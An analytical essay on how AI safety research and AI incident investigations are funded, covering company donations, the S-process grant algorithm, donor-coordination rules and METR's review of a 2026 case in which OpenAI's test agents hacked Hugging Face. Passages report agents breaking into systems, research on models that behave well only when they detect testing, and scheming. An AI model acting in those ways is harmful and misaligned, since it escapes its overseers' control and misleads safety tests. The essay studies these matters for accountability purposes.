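Donated computing is effectively an earmark even if the donor attaches no conditions, because it can't be used for anything else. Suppose a fund has £9 million in cash and £5 million in cloud credits. A theory project costs £100,000 in cash, while an experiment costs £50,000 in cash and £50,000 in computing. If the fund supports equal numbers of each, it can afford 60 theory projects and 60 experiments, with £2 million of credits left unused. To use all the credits, it has to fund 100 experiments, which leaves enough cash for only 40 theory projects. With £14 million in cash, it could have funded 70 of each.

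An administrator should be willing to leave credits unused, although a donor may then conclude that it gave too much. Credits also cost the donor less than cash if it has spare machines, and researchers who learn its system may become customers. Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reports that some in the industry warned against relying too heavily on international technology companies. It quotes Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a British cloud provider that competes with AWS.

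Access to models may affect research more than access to machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now lists credits for APIs, which let outsiders send requests to a company's model. Researchers with free credits for one company's models will tend to study those models. This could expose that company to more criticism than its rivals, so donating credits doesn't necessarily benefit the donor. An ordinary API shows only a model's outputs, so researchers who want to examine internal workings need a model with public parameters or special permission from the developer.

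The companies also decide who can study their unreleased models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that some researchers doubt how much voluntary coalitions can achieve while private companies largely control access to the most powerful systems. In its announcement, OpenAI promises money but no access to unreleased models. A company can therefore fund independent research without any say in grant selection and still control which experiments are possible.

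### Hopes of renewal

Finally, donors can influence a fund's staff if the staff hope for more money from them. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer. AISI has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI therefore will not need OpenAI's money for a second round soon, but it may want company donors for later programmes.

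If OpenAI didn't give again, a programme of the same size would lose about a fifth of its money. AISI could absorb the loss more easily than most charities because the British government pays for its core work. It may worry more about losing access to models, since it advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. A company that disliked a funded study could restrict that access without reducing its donation. The Forum is more exposed than AISI because the companies that pay for its fund are also its members.

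Grantees have their own reasons for caution. The Alignment Project pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the type of project, and AISI advises researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. AISI expects its standard reporting rules to apply in most cases, with additional considerations for projects backed by venture capital. The first-round announcement for the AI Safety Fund included a promise to make results public. That promise protects readers better than a case-by-case rule, provided the Forum keeps it for disappointing results too.

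Some of the funded work could be uncomfortable for AI companies. The ELLIS team studies whether models can tell when someone is testing them. If they can, they might behave well in a company's safety tests and differently afterwards. The British science ministry is paying for that project, so it isn't evidence that companies will fund unwelcome research. Apollo Research's project on scheming is better evidence, because its money came from a fund that the companies helped to create. But neither project singles out one company, and both could produce tools that companies want.

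### The case for money from elsewhere

*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that company-funded research needs a counterweight. It gives four reasons:

- Companies benefit from racing ahead and from playing down catastrophic risks, and they prefer solutions that improve their finances.
- Outside researchers may be more willing to contradict a company or point out that it is acting irresponsibly.
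- Companies favour methods that suit their strengths, such as testing large models, and neglect others that could lead to new kinds of safety work.
- Companies hire established researchers but do little to train new ones.

The third reason is the easiest to check, but the ARM Fund gives no count of papers or grants to support it. The AI Safety Fund's record is consistent with it, since seven of its 11 projects are about testing, but the Alignment Project's record is less so. Besides the four Canadian projects, AISI describes three grants in detail. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, so that people can follow its reasoning. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget. At Stanford,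 Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that makes the outcome more predictable.

With the ELLIS study, that makes eight projects. Only two, one on rare failures and one on test awareness, are mainly about testing. AISI and its partners chose which projects to publicise, so the eight are not a fair sample of the 60, but they show that a fund can take company money and still pay for theory. The two funds have different mandates, administrators and donors, and the mandates seem the simplest explanation for the difference in topics. The Forum's founders asked for evaluations and red teaming, and AISI asked for ways to prevent harm.

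The reply to the ARM Fund is that companies have models, computing power and knowledge that outsiders lack. OpenAI makes this argument for its own alignment research, which it says depends on access to frontier models and is often difficult for independent researchers. But OpenAI largely agrees with the ARM Fund on how to divide the work. It accepts that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research, and that outside teams should explore ideas that might matter if today's dominant methods stop working.

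They disagree more about who should pay for the outside share. The companies' advantages are a good reason for them to provide access and advice, but not for them to choose the projects. A company doesn't need a vote to tell reviewers that its own staff have already tried a method and failed. Most of the ARM Fund's reasons concern who chooses the research and who carries it out, so they don't imply a ban on company money. Its point about dissent is the exception, because a researcher may hesitate to criticise a donor even if an independent panel awarded the grant.

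Refusing company money would also be a large loss for so small a field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work and Transformer's own main funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. OpenAI's single grant equals more than 60% of that. Without company money, the field would depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, and researchers might become as reluctant to contradict its views as they are to contradict a company's. Public money is one alternative. The British research agency ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, has its own £59 million programme on safeguarded AI. But whoever funds them, researchers who want to study an unreleased model still need permission from the company that built it.

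## Allocation by algorithm in philanthropic AI safety funds

The Alignment Project's funders may each score applications by their own criteria, and outsiders can't tell how much those scores affect the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly supports work on risks from AI, also relies on several people's judgements, but a computer program combines them under fixed rules. SFF calls this the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also gave to the AI Safety Fund, developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

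The S-Process was designed for several funders, and some early rounds had more than one. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Tallinn as the only funder, as he has been in the main rounds since. SFF is no longer strictly a pooled fund, but a fund with many donors could use the same method to draw on their judgement without letting each donor pick projects.

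### How the program divides the money

SFF and the funder invite a panel of evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender estimates the marginal value of money for each applicant, which is how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. This value normally falls as an applicant's most useful plans are funded. In a round in late 2021, recommenders set three numbers per applicant: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. They met several times to discuss their disagreements and could revise the numbers until the last meeting.

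The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The program then allocates the budget in small increments, which were $1,000 each in 2021. It assigns each increment to the recommender with the highest marginal value on the funder's curves, then gives it to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves. Both values then fall slightly, and the program repeats the process until the money runs out.

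Suppose one recommender has a budget of 100 to divide between two projects. The next unit is worth 10 − x/10 to project X and 8 − y/10 to project Y, where x and y are the amounts each has already received. The first 20 units all go to X, which lowers its marginal value to 8, the same as Y's. After that the program alternates between the two, so X stays 20 ahead. When the money runs out, X has 60 and Y has 40, and another unit would be worth 4 to either. The total value is 660, compared with 650 for an even split and 500 if X got everything.

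### Raising one recommender's weight

Now suppose that two recommenders, Ann and Ben, share the budget of 100. Both value Y at 8 − y/10. Ann also values X at 10 − x/10, and Ben values a third project, Z, at 10 − z/10. Neither sees any use in the other's favourite. If the program gives them turns in proportion to their budgets, the funder's choice of weights has these effects:

| Ann's budget | Ben's budget | X | Y | Z |
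|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 30 |

Moving 10 from Ben's budget to Ann's does not change the grants. With equal budgets of 50, each recommender spends 40 on a favourite and 10 on Y. When Ann has 60 and Ben has 40, Ann pays the full 20 for Y and Ben spends his whole budget on Z. The recommenders offset each other, much as an administrator offsets an earmark. Moving more than 10 would change the grants, because Ben could no longer afford the 40 for Z. A recommender's budget can therefore be a poor measure of that person's influence.

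Overlapping interests also give recommenders a reason to misstate their values. If the budgets are equal and Ben claims that Y is worthless, he spends all 50 on Z and leaves Y to Ann, who gives 15 to Y and 35 to X. By Ben's true values, this outcome is worth 484, compared with 460 if he is honest. The funder can discourage this kind of gaming only if it notices. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Chen, Habryka says such gaming is one reason the funder should move last, after reading the recommenders' reasoning, since it can then give less to anyone who seems to be leaving good applicants for others to fund.

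Moving last also reassures the funder, who can see which grants another million dollars would produce before deciding whether to give it.

### Champions and conflicts of interest

The S-process favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Suppose one of six recommenders rates the first dollar for an unusual project at 10 and the other five rate it at zero, while all six rate a conventional project at 5. Averaging the ratings would favour the conventional project, 5 to 1.7, but in the S-process the recommender who gave the 10 funds the unusual project first.

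This protects ideas that a committee would reject for being strange, but it also makes the fund more likely to back a bad project that a recommender overrates. If each of 12 recommenders independently had a 10% chance of badly overrating a project, the chance that at least one did so would be 72%. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, yet it received a recommendation of $667,000.

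SFF partly balances this with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member that uses the average of everyone's curves. Tallinn can weight it like any other recommender, and in 2025 it allocated about a tenth of the money.

In the late 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't give it money. The recusal hurts an applicant less than it would under majority voting, because the applicant needs only one other enthusiastic recommender to get funding.

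Two of the 2025 recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, for example, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got that year's third-largest recommendation, $1.61 million. Recommenders in a different part of the panel directed 97% of it. This is consistent with a conflict rule that worked, but no such rule can stop panel members from thinking well of an organisation because they know and respect the colleagues who run it.

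### Where the money went in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2 million in its first round, in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its announced rounds, including 2025, add up to about $146 million, of which $9.6 million came through a round organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023. In 2025 SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million but recommended $34.3 million, split among nearly 90 grants. The five largest made up 24% of that total and went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, the AI Policy Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SecureDNA and Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs.

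The 2025 panel had a main track and two smaller ones, for work on AI and freedom and on AI and fairness.

| Who directed the money | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | 44% |
| Freedom track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | 41% |
| Fairness track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | 5% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | None given | $3.58 million | 10% |

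The tracks had no fixed budgets and did not keep to their own subjects, although they look like funding windows. The three freedom recommenders directed almost eight times as much money as the three fairness recommenders. Tallinn may have trusted the freedom recommenders more, or they may have seen more uses for the money. He could also make final adjustments to the amounts, and SFF doesn't separate the effect of those adjustments from the program's. Applications flagged for freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.8 million. Even if all of that came from the freedom recommenders, they directed at least $2.2 million to applications without that flag. SFF says that recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the division means less.

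About 28% of the total was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the applicant raises money elsewhere. Applicants chose their own terms. SFF adds 25 cents to each outside dollar the Centre for the Governance of AI raises, so the Centre must raise about $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation gets $3 for each outside dollar, so it must raise $90,000 to claim $270,000.

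The program gave a boost to applicants who accepted such terms, because their grants would also bring in outside money. This makes sense if that money is additional. But it also favours organisations that are already good at raising money, and it lets donors who have no say in the S-process influence its results by choosing whom to support.

Because the recommenders have already drawn their curves, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also calculate what a larger budget would have paid for. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the program would divide an extra $5 million, and then an extra $15 million in total. The AI testing organisation METR would get $220,000 from the first $5 million and another $990,000 from the next $10 million. Grants paid through SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would get $780,000 and then only $170,000 more.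 SFF changed how it weighted recommenders after the first $5 million, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, these figures are more informative to other donors than a list of winners, since they indicate where new money would be most useful.

### Choices the program doesn't make

The algorithm can divide money only among applicants whom the recommenders consider, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) filters applicants before that stage. Under SFF's 2026 rules, only applicants who receive a Speculation Grant, a quick early payment, are guaranteed consideration. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators who approve these grants. Recommenders can add applicants themselves, but more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

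SFF later repays Speculators' budgets based on the results of the round. This gives them a reason to fund what they expect recommenders to like, so an unusual applicant may never reach the one recommender who would have championed it.

The administrator can intervene too. Habryka told Chen that managers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy groups, which delayed money for about 25 organisations. His guesses at the sum ranged from $3 million to $10 million. This is his side of a dispute, and he was planning a rival platform at the time. But SFF's own *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* confirms that decisions happen outside the program. An affiliated company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, decides which grants to facilitate and which to object to, after receiving non-binding opinions from outside organisations.

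The choice of recommenders matters as much as the choice of applicants. SFF and the funder draw up the list of candidate recommenders together. All three freedom and fairness recommenders publicly named in 2024 served again in 2025, while the named main-track recommenders were all new. SFF could measure each recommender's influence by rerunning the allocation program without that person's curves, then publish the difference in grants. It already has the data, though recommenders who asked for anonymity might object.

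Lastly, a single funder sets the priorities, weighs the recommenders and has the final say. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), puts about $29 million of the 2025 money in AI and $2.5 million in biosecurity. If Tallinn's priorities are the fund's criteria, this concentration isn't selection bias under the definition used here, though a second donor with other priorities would see it differently. SFF seems to recognise that its usual process misses some good work. In 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which it says should reach projects that its earlier rounds may not have supported. Tallinn funds these rounds too, so they widen the range of subjects without adding a new source of money.

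### What several donors gain by coordinating

A fund with several donors has to reconcile its donors' preferences as well as its evaluators' judgments. Suppose two donors each have 50 to give. The first values projects A and C, and the second values B and C. If the first gives to A and the second to B, each sees 50 spent on a project it values. If both give to C, each sees 100. They still may not both choose C. If the first likes A 10% more than C, and the second likes B 10% more than C, each does better by funding its own favourite, whatever the other does.

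A fund could solve this with the Nash product rule, named after the mathematician John Nash. Donors report how much they value a dollar in each project, and the fund chooses the division of the whole budget that makes the product of the donors' benefits as large as possible. Let cᵢ be donor i's contribution, vᵢⱼ the value it puts on a dollar in project j, and dⱼ the money project j receives. Donor i's benefit is uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼdⱼ, and the rule maximises

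u₁^c₁ × u₂^c₂ × … × uₙ^cₙ

The exponents give larger contributors more weight, but in the example they are equal and don't affect the ranking. With all values equal to 1, funding each donor's favourite separately yields benefits of 50 and 50, a product of 2,500. Putting everything in C yields 100 and 100, a product of 10,000, so the rule chooses C. If each donor valued its own favourite more than twice as highly as C, the rule would instead give 50 to each favourite.

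The rule has three useful guarantees if donors report truthfully. No other division could make one donor better off without making another worse off. Each donor also gets at least as much benefit as its own money could have produced alone. And the fund can divide the bill so that nobody pays for a project it considers worthless, by charging donor i this amount for project j:

cᵢ × vᵢⱼdⱼ / uᵢ

Each donor's charges add up to that donor's contribution and, at the maximum, the charges for each project add up to its budget. A donor who places no value on B pays nothing towards it. An ordinary common pool doesn't offer this protection, and it could matter to a company whose shareholders want to know what their money bought.

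But the Nash product rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose the first donor values A at 1.1 and C at 1, while the second values only C. If both are honest, the rule gives all 100 to C, which is worth 100 to each. If the first donor pretends to care only about A, the rule gives 50 to each project. The first donor's benefit rises to 105 because the second is still paying for C, while the second donor's benefit falls to 50.

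### Donors who care about the worst-served project

The rule for linear values treats projects as substitutes, so enough money for one can make up for giving another none. But some projects work only together. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors with Leontief preferences, who judge a budget by the project that gets the least money relative to what it should get. A fund for AI incidents might have such preferences if it needed both investigators and a secure laboratory and could do little with only one.

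The same two donors have 50 each, but the first donor's benefit is now the smaller of the amounts in A and C, and the second's is the smaller of the amounts in B and C. If each donor splits its money evenly without considering the other, A and B get 25 each and C gets 50. Each donor's benefit is then 25, and half of the money in C is wasted.

They can improve on this by taking turns adjusting their own gifts. The first donor sees that the second has put 25 in C, so it moves money until A and C both have 37.5. The second then raises B and lowers C until both have 31.25. If they continue, all three projects and each donor's benefit approach 33.3. At that point neither donor can gain by moving its own money. *Funding Public Goods via Best-Response Dynamics*, a set of slides by Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), presents this kind of step-by-step adjustment as a way to fund public goods.

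A central fund can go directly to the end point, which also maximises the Nash product for these preferences. The mechanism has a stronger guarantee than the rule for linear values, since neither a single donor nor a group acting together can gain by misreporting preferences.

That guarantee depends on the extreme assumption that donors have Leontief preferences. Under these preferences, if a donor cares equally about interpretability and model testing, and interpretability has $9 million and testing $10 million, another million for testing is worth nothing to that donor. Most donors would probably put some value on it. The Nash product rule for linear values has the opposite flaw, because it counts a project's hundredth million as being as useful as its first. The S-process allows for falling marginal values, which is more realistic, but it has no comparable guarantee against gaming.

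Both mechanisms also assume that donors contribute fixed sums and that any amount of money does some good, but many projects need a minimum. If two studies each need 80 to start and the fund has 100, a rule that gives each 50 wastes the money because neither can start. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019) tested a simpler solution in laboratory experiments where several projects each needed a minimum sum and participants could contribute through an intermediary. The intermediary helped only when it was committed to spending the money on projects that benefited the group. Without that commitment, participants gave less and fewer projects succeeded. For a safety fund, a binding rule on what the administrator may support could matter more than a sophisticated way to combine preferences.

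### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses a different principle, adding public or philanthropic money to projects that attract many separate donors. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, if 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and no match. The matching fund is limited, so administrators usually scale down the payments. The formula rewards projects with wide support, but one donor can turn $100 into $10,000, before scaling, by splitting the gift among 100 fake identities.

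Checking donors' identities doesn't prevent manipulation of quadratic funding, because real donors can collude. Suppose two AI companies each give $1 million to a different project. With no other donors, each project gets $1 million. If each company instead splits its $1 million equally between the two projects, each project gets $2 million, although neither company has spent more. In a safety fund with five corporate donors who meet regularly, such an agreement would be easy to make and hard to prove. Quadratic funding suits large groups of small donors who don't know one another.

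### A platform for several funders

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, brings back the multiple funders that SFF has lacked since 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF's process four times, is an evaluator in the platform's first round and expects the round to involve about $20 million. He is hardly a neutral source, since he recommends the platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. According to the version of that post on the forum LessWrong, applications closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations should follow by about 23 October.

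Funders and evaluators each list grants in the order they would make them. *Lightcone Commons* has funders who want the same grant split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder is distributing $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $150,000 and $50,000 towards a $200,000 grant that both want. The smaller funder could still save its $50,000 by hiding its interest and letting the larger one pay, but it then risks losing the grant if the larger funder's money runs out first.

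Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, or $40,000 on $2 million. The fee pays for work that would otherwise depend on volunteers, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what large funders already like. SFF's Speculators have a similar incentive to anticipate other people's tastes, but evaluators on the new platform gain personally.

### Keeping control or trusting staff

Other philanthropic funds leave these choices to people rather than a formula. Ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative, in October 2025. It pools only part of the money, and its members, which include the MacArthur and Ford foundations and Omidyar Network, make their own grants with the rest. The initiative covers AI's effect on people and society, which is a broader subject than safety.

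The foundations' own grants work like earmarks, and the common pool can offset them only up to the size of its own budget. It would offset them best by making its grants last, after the members had disclosed theirs. The arrangement may still attract foundations that would refuse to give up all control, and the pool can support work that no single member considers its responsibility.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and opened its programmes to other donors as a set of funds. A donor chooses a cause, such as AI, and Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants. This is soft earmarking on the Grand Bargain's scale, and it makes the staff's judgement very important. Habryka told Chen that Coefficient Giving had become much less open about its reasoning and that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. He is competing for the same donors,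 but Coefficient Giving could answer the complaint about openness by publishing more.

Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which can adjust its giving when others join. Suppose Good Ventures planned to put $80 million into the AI fund and another donor adds $10 million. If Good Ventures then gives $70 million and spends the difference on global health, the new donor has in effect paid for global health. To prevent this, an outside donor would need Good Ventures to commit its contribution first.

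## Paying for the investigation of AI incidents: present arrangements and proposals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped it check its findings. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate 91-page report. METR's donors in effect paid for the staff who worked on it and OpenAI supplied the computing, with no money from a common fund.

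### Who paid the investigators

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits that were good only for OpenAI's models. That is about $22,000 per person per day on site, so the credits were probably worth more than the staff's time there. The team relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to read the evidence. With cash, it could have used another company's model, although OpenAI might have refused to let its records go to a rival.

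METR gets almost all its funding from donations. Its donors include several foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's website lists donors but not amounts, so outsiders can't tell from the list how much METR depends on any one donor.

Redwood relies more visibly on a single funder. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the current grant at $36 million. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had earlier given Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months for general support. General support is unearmarked, so an organisation can send someone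 to an incident at short notice without asking its donor to approve a new project.

### What OpenAI allowed them to see

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

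OpenAI also set the dates that the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal scope began on 26 June, but almost everything its team reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

METR has also listed the access a thorough investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares that list with the access OpenAI provided.

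| Access a thorough investigation needs | Access in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Not for the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
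| Retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI first agreed to give METR's team two days on site with about 285 transcripts. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much larger set.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe, and it reported no such removal. This protects readers better than an ordinary confidentiality clause because the company can't easily hide that it has deleted a finding.

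### Investigators who need the company's consent

METR took no money from OpenAI but depended on it for access. In a footnote, METR's team says it was aware that a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This awareness affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though the team stands by its conclusions. A fund's staff may hesitate in the same way when they fear losing a donor. Refusing company money doesn't remove that pressure if investigators still depend on companies for access.

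Consent can also bias the choice of cases. Suppose AI companies have ten serious incidents and invite investigators to the five in which their safeguards worked best. Even if all five reports were accurate, the public would overestimate the safeguards. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers have found further incidents involving OpenAI's agents and say the company knew about them and kept quiet. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

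A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms too restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates US plane crashes, and suggested legislation to compel AI companies to accept it after sufficiently serious incidents. The board has public funding and legal powers, so it doesn't need an airline's invitation. More donations to METR would pay for more investigators but wouldn't give them those powers.

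### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

METR has tried to keep its funding independent of the companies it studies. Its *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She also said that fundraising limited METR's ability to hire, so the stricter rule may cost it money it could use for hiring.

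The rule still allows some indirect ties. A former employee may hold the same shares as a current one. An employee could also give unearmarked money to a pooled fund that later chooses to support METR. The fund would prevent the employee from directing the money but make the money's source harder to trace.

These ties may soon matter more. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, and investigators would receive only a small part of it.

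Suppose a philanthropic fund holds $30 million in an AI company's shares and $10 million in cash. If a serious incident halves the share price, the fund shrinks from $40 million to $25 million just when it has to pay for an expensive investigation. The fund can avoid this by selling donated shares and keeping its reserve in cash. The donor's financial interest in the findings is harder to remove. A donor who still owns $1 billion of those shares loses $10 million if a critical report lowers the price by 1%, which may be far more than the investigation cost.

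More donors would reduce dependence on any one of them. Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, quotes Cari Tuna as saying that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Dustin Moskovitz. But if the new donors' money also comes from AI shares, their gifts will tend to fall at the same time.

Concentrated funding also makes investigators easier to attack. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the METR report as part of a coordinated campaign and links advocacy groups through shared donors and past jobs. The article is hostile, and a shared donor is weak evidence that a finding is wrong, but investigators with more varied funding could answer the accusation more easily.

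Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in established industries. Payment would let more organisations do the work, but they could lose a client by reporting unwelcome findings, unless the money came through a body that the client didn't control.

### The industry's proposed testing body

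In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. He expects the industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

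The body would mainly test models, so its founders would have to give it a separate duty to investigate incidents. They would also have to decide whether companies pay for their own tests or contribute to a common budget. If companies pay for their own tests, the body has a reason to please its biggest customers. A common budget weakens that incentive, though a company that supplies 40% of it could still threaten to leave.

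Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules and says the dispute is over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these companies, but the concern is reasonable. If every model had to pass tests costing $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on testing one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 5%. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove the smaller company's disadvantage, but limits on the largest companies' votes would still be needed to stop them from writing tests that suit their own products.

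Competition law may also restrict what rivals can do together. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, considers collective safety more important than first obtaining an exemption. He compared the cooperation to airlines and aircraft makers working together on safety. A bill before Congress would give a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This exemption might not cover an agreement to share the cost of investigations. Such an agreement should raise fewer objections than one on when to release products, particularly if any developer can join on the same terms.

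### Auditors, insurers and reporting bodies

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. If each company hires its own, the money is not pooled, and a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Some scholars propose a more formal version in which developers pay government-licensed private verifiers for certification. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that nobody in this arrangement loses money when a verifier is wrong.

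AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance and points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for crash safety. American car insurers jointly fund the institute, and they want accurate ratings because they pay when cars injure people. The institute is thus a pooled fund whose donors benefit more from accurate findings than from favourable ones. Incident investigations could be harder to keep neutral, because an insurer facing a large claim gains if the report blames someone it doesn't insure.

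The closest proposal to a common incident fund also comes from insurance. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Frontier AI companies would put their own money at risk, and the insurer would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. Members would have a reason to watch one another, because one company's accident would cost them all. They would also share an interest in avoiding findings that led to stricter rules for everyone. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), so he has a professional interest in AI insurance.

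Some other proposals concern reporting. The Shared AI Findings Exchange is meant for incident reports, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include a May 2026 brief on reporting and responding to incidents. In October 2026, 415 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set standards and record cases in which AI systems escape containment. Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI* lists their three recommendations, none of which includes a source of funding. Compulsory reports would make it harder for a company to hide an incident, but someone would still have to pay to investigate its cause.

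### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. The company was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, which would make the stake worth almost $50 billion. A $20 million cash reserve for investigations would equal 0.04% of that.

Anthropic is the fund's only announced donor, so it is not a pooled fund. It will be a limited-liability company, which gives its owner more control than a charitable foundation would and requires less disclosure. Anthropic has named the labour market as one possible focus and ruled out lobbying and political giving, but it has not settled the fund's governance or beneficiaries. It has not announced incident investigation as one of the fund's purposes.

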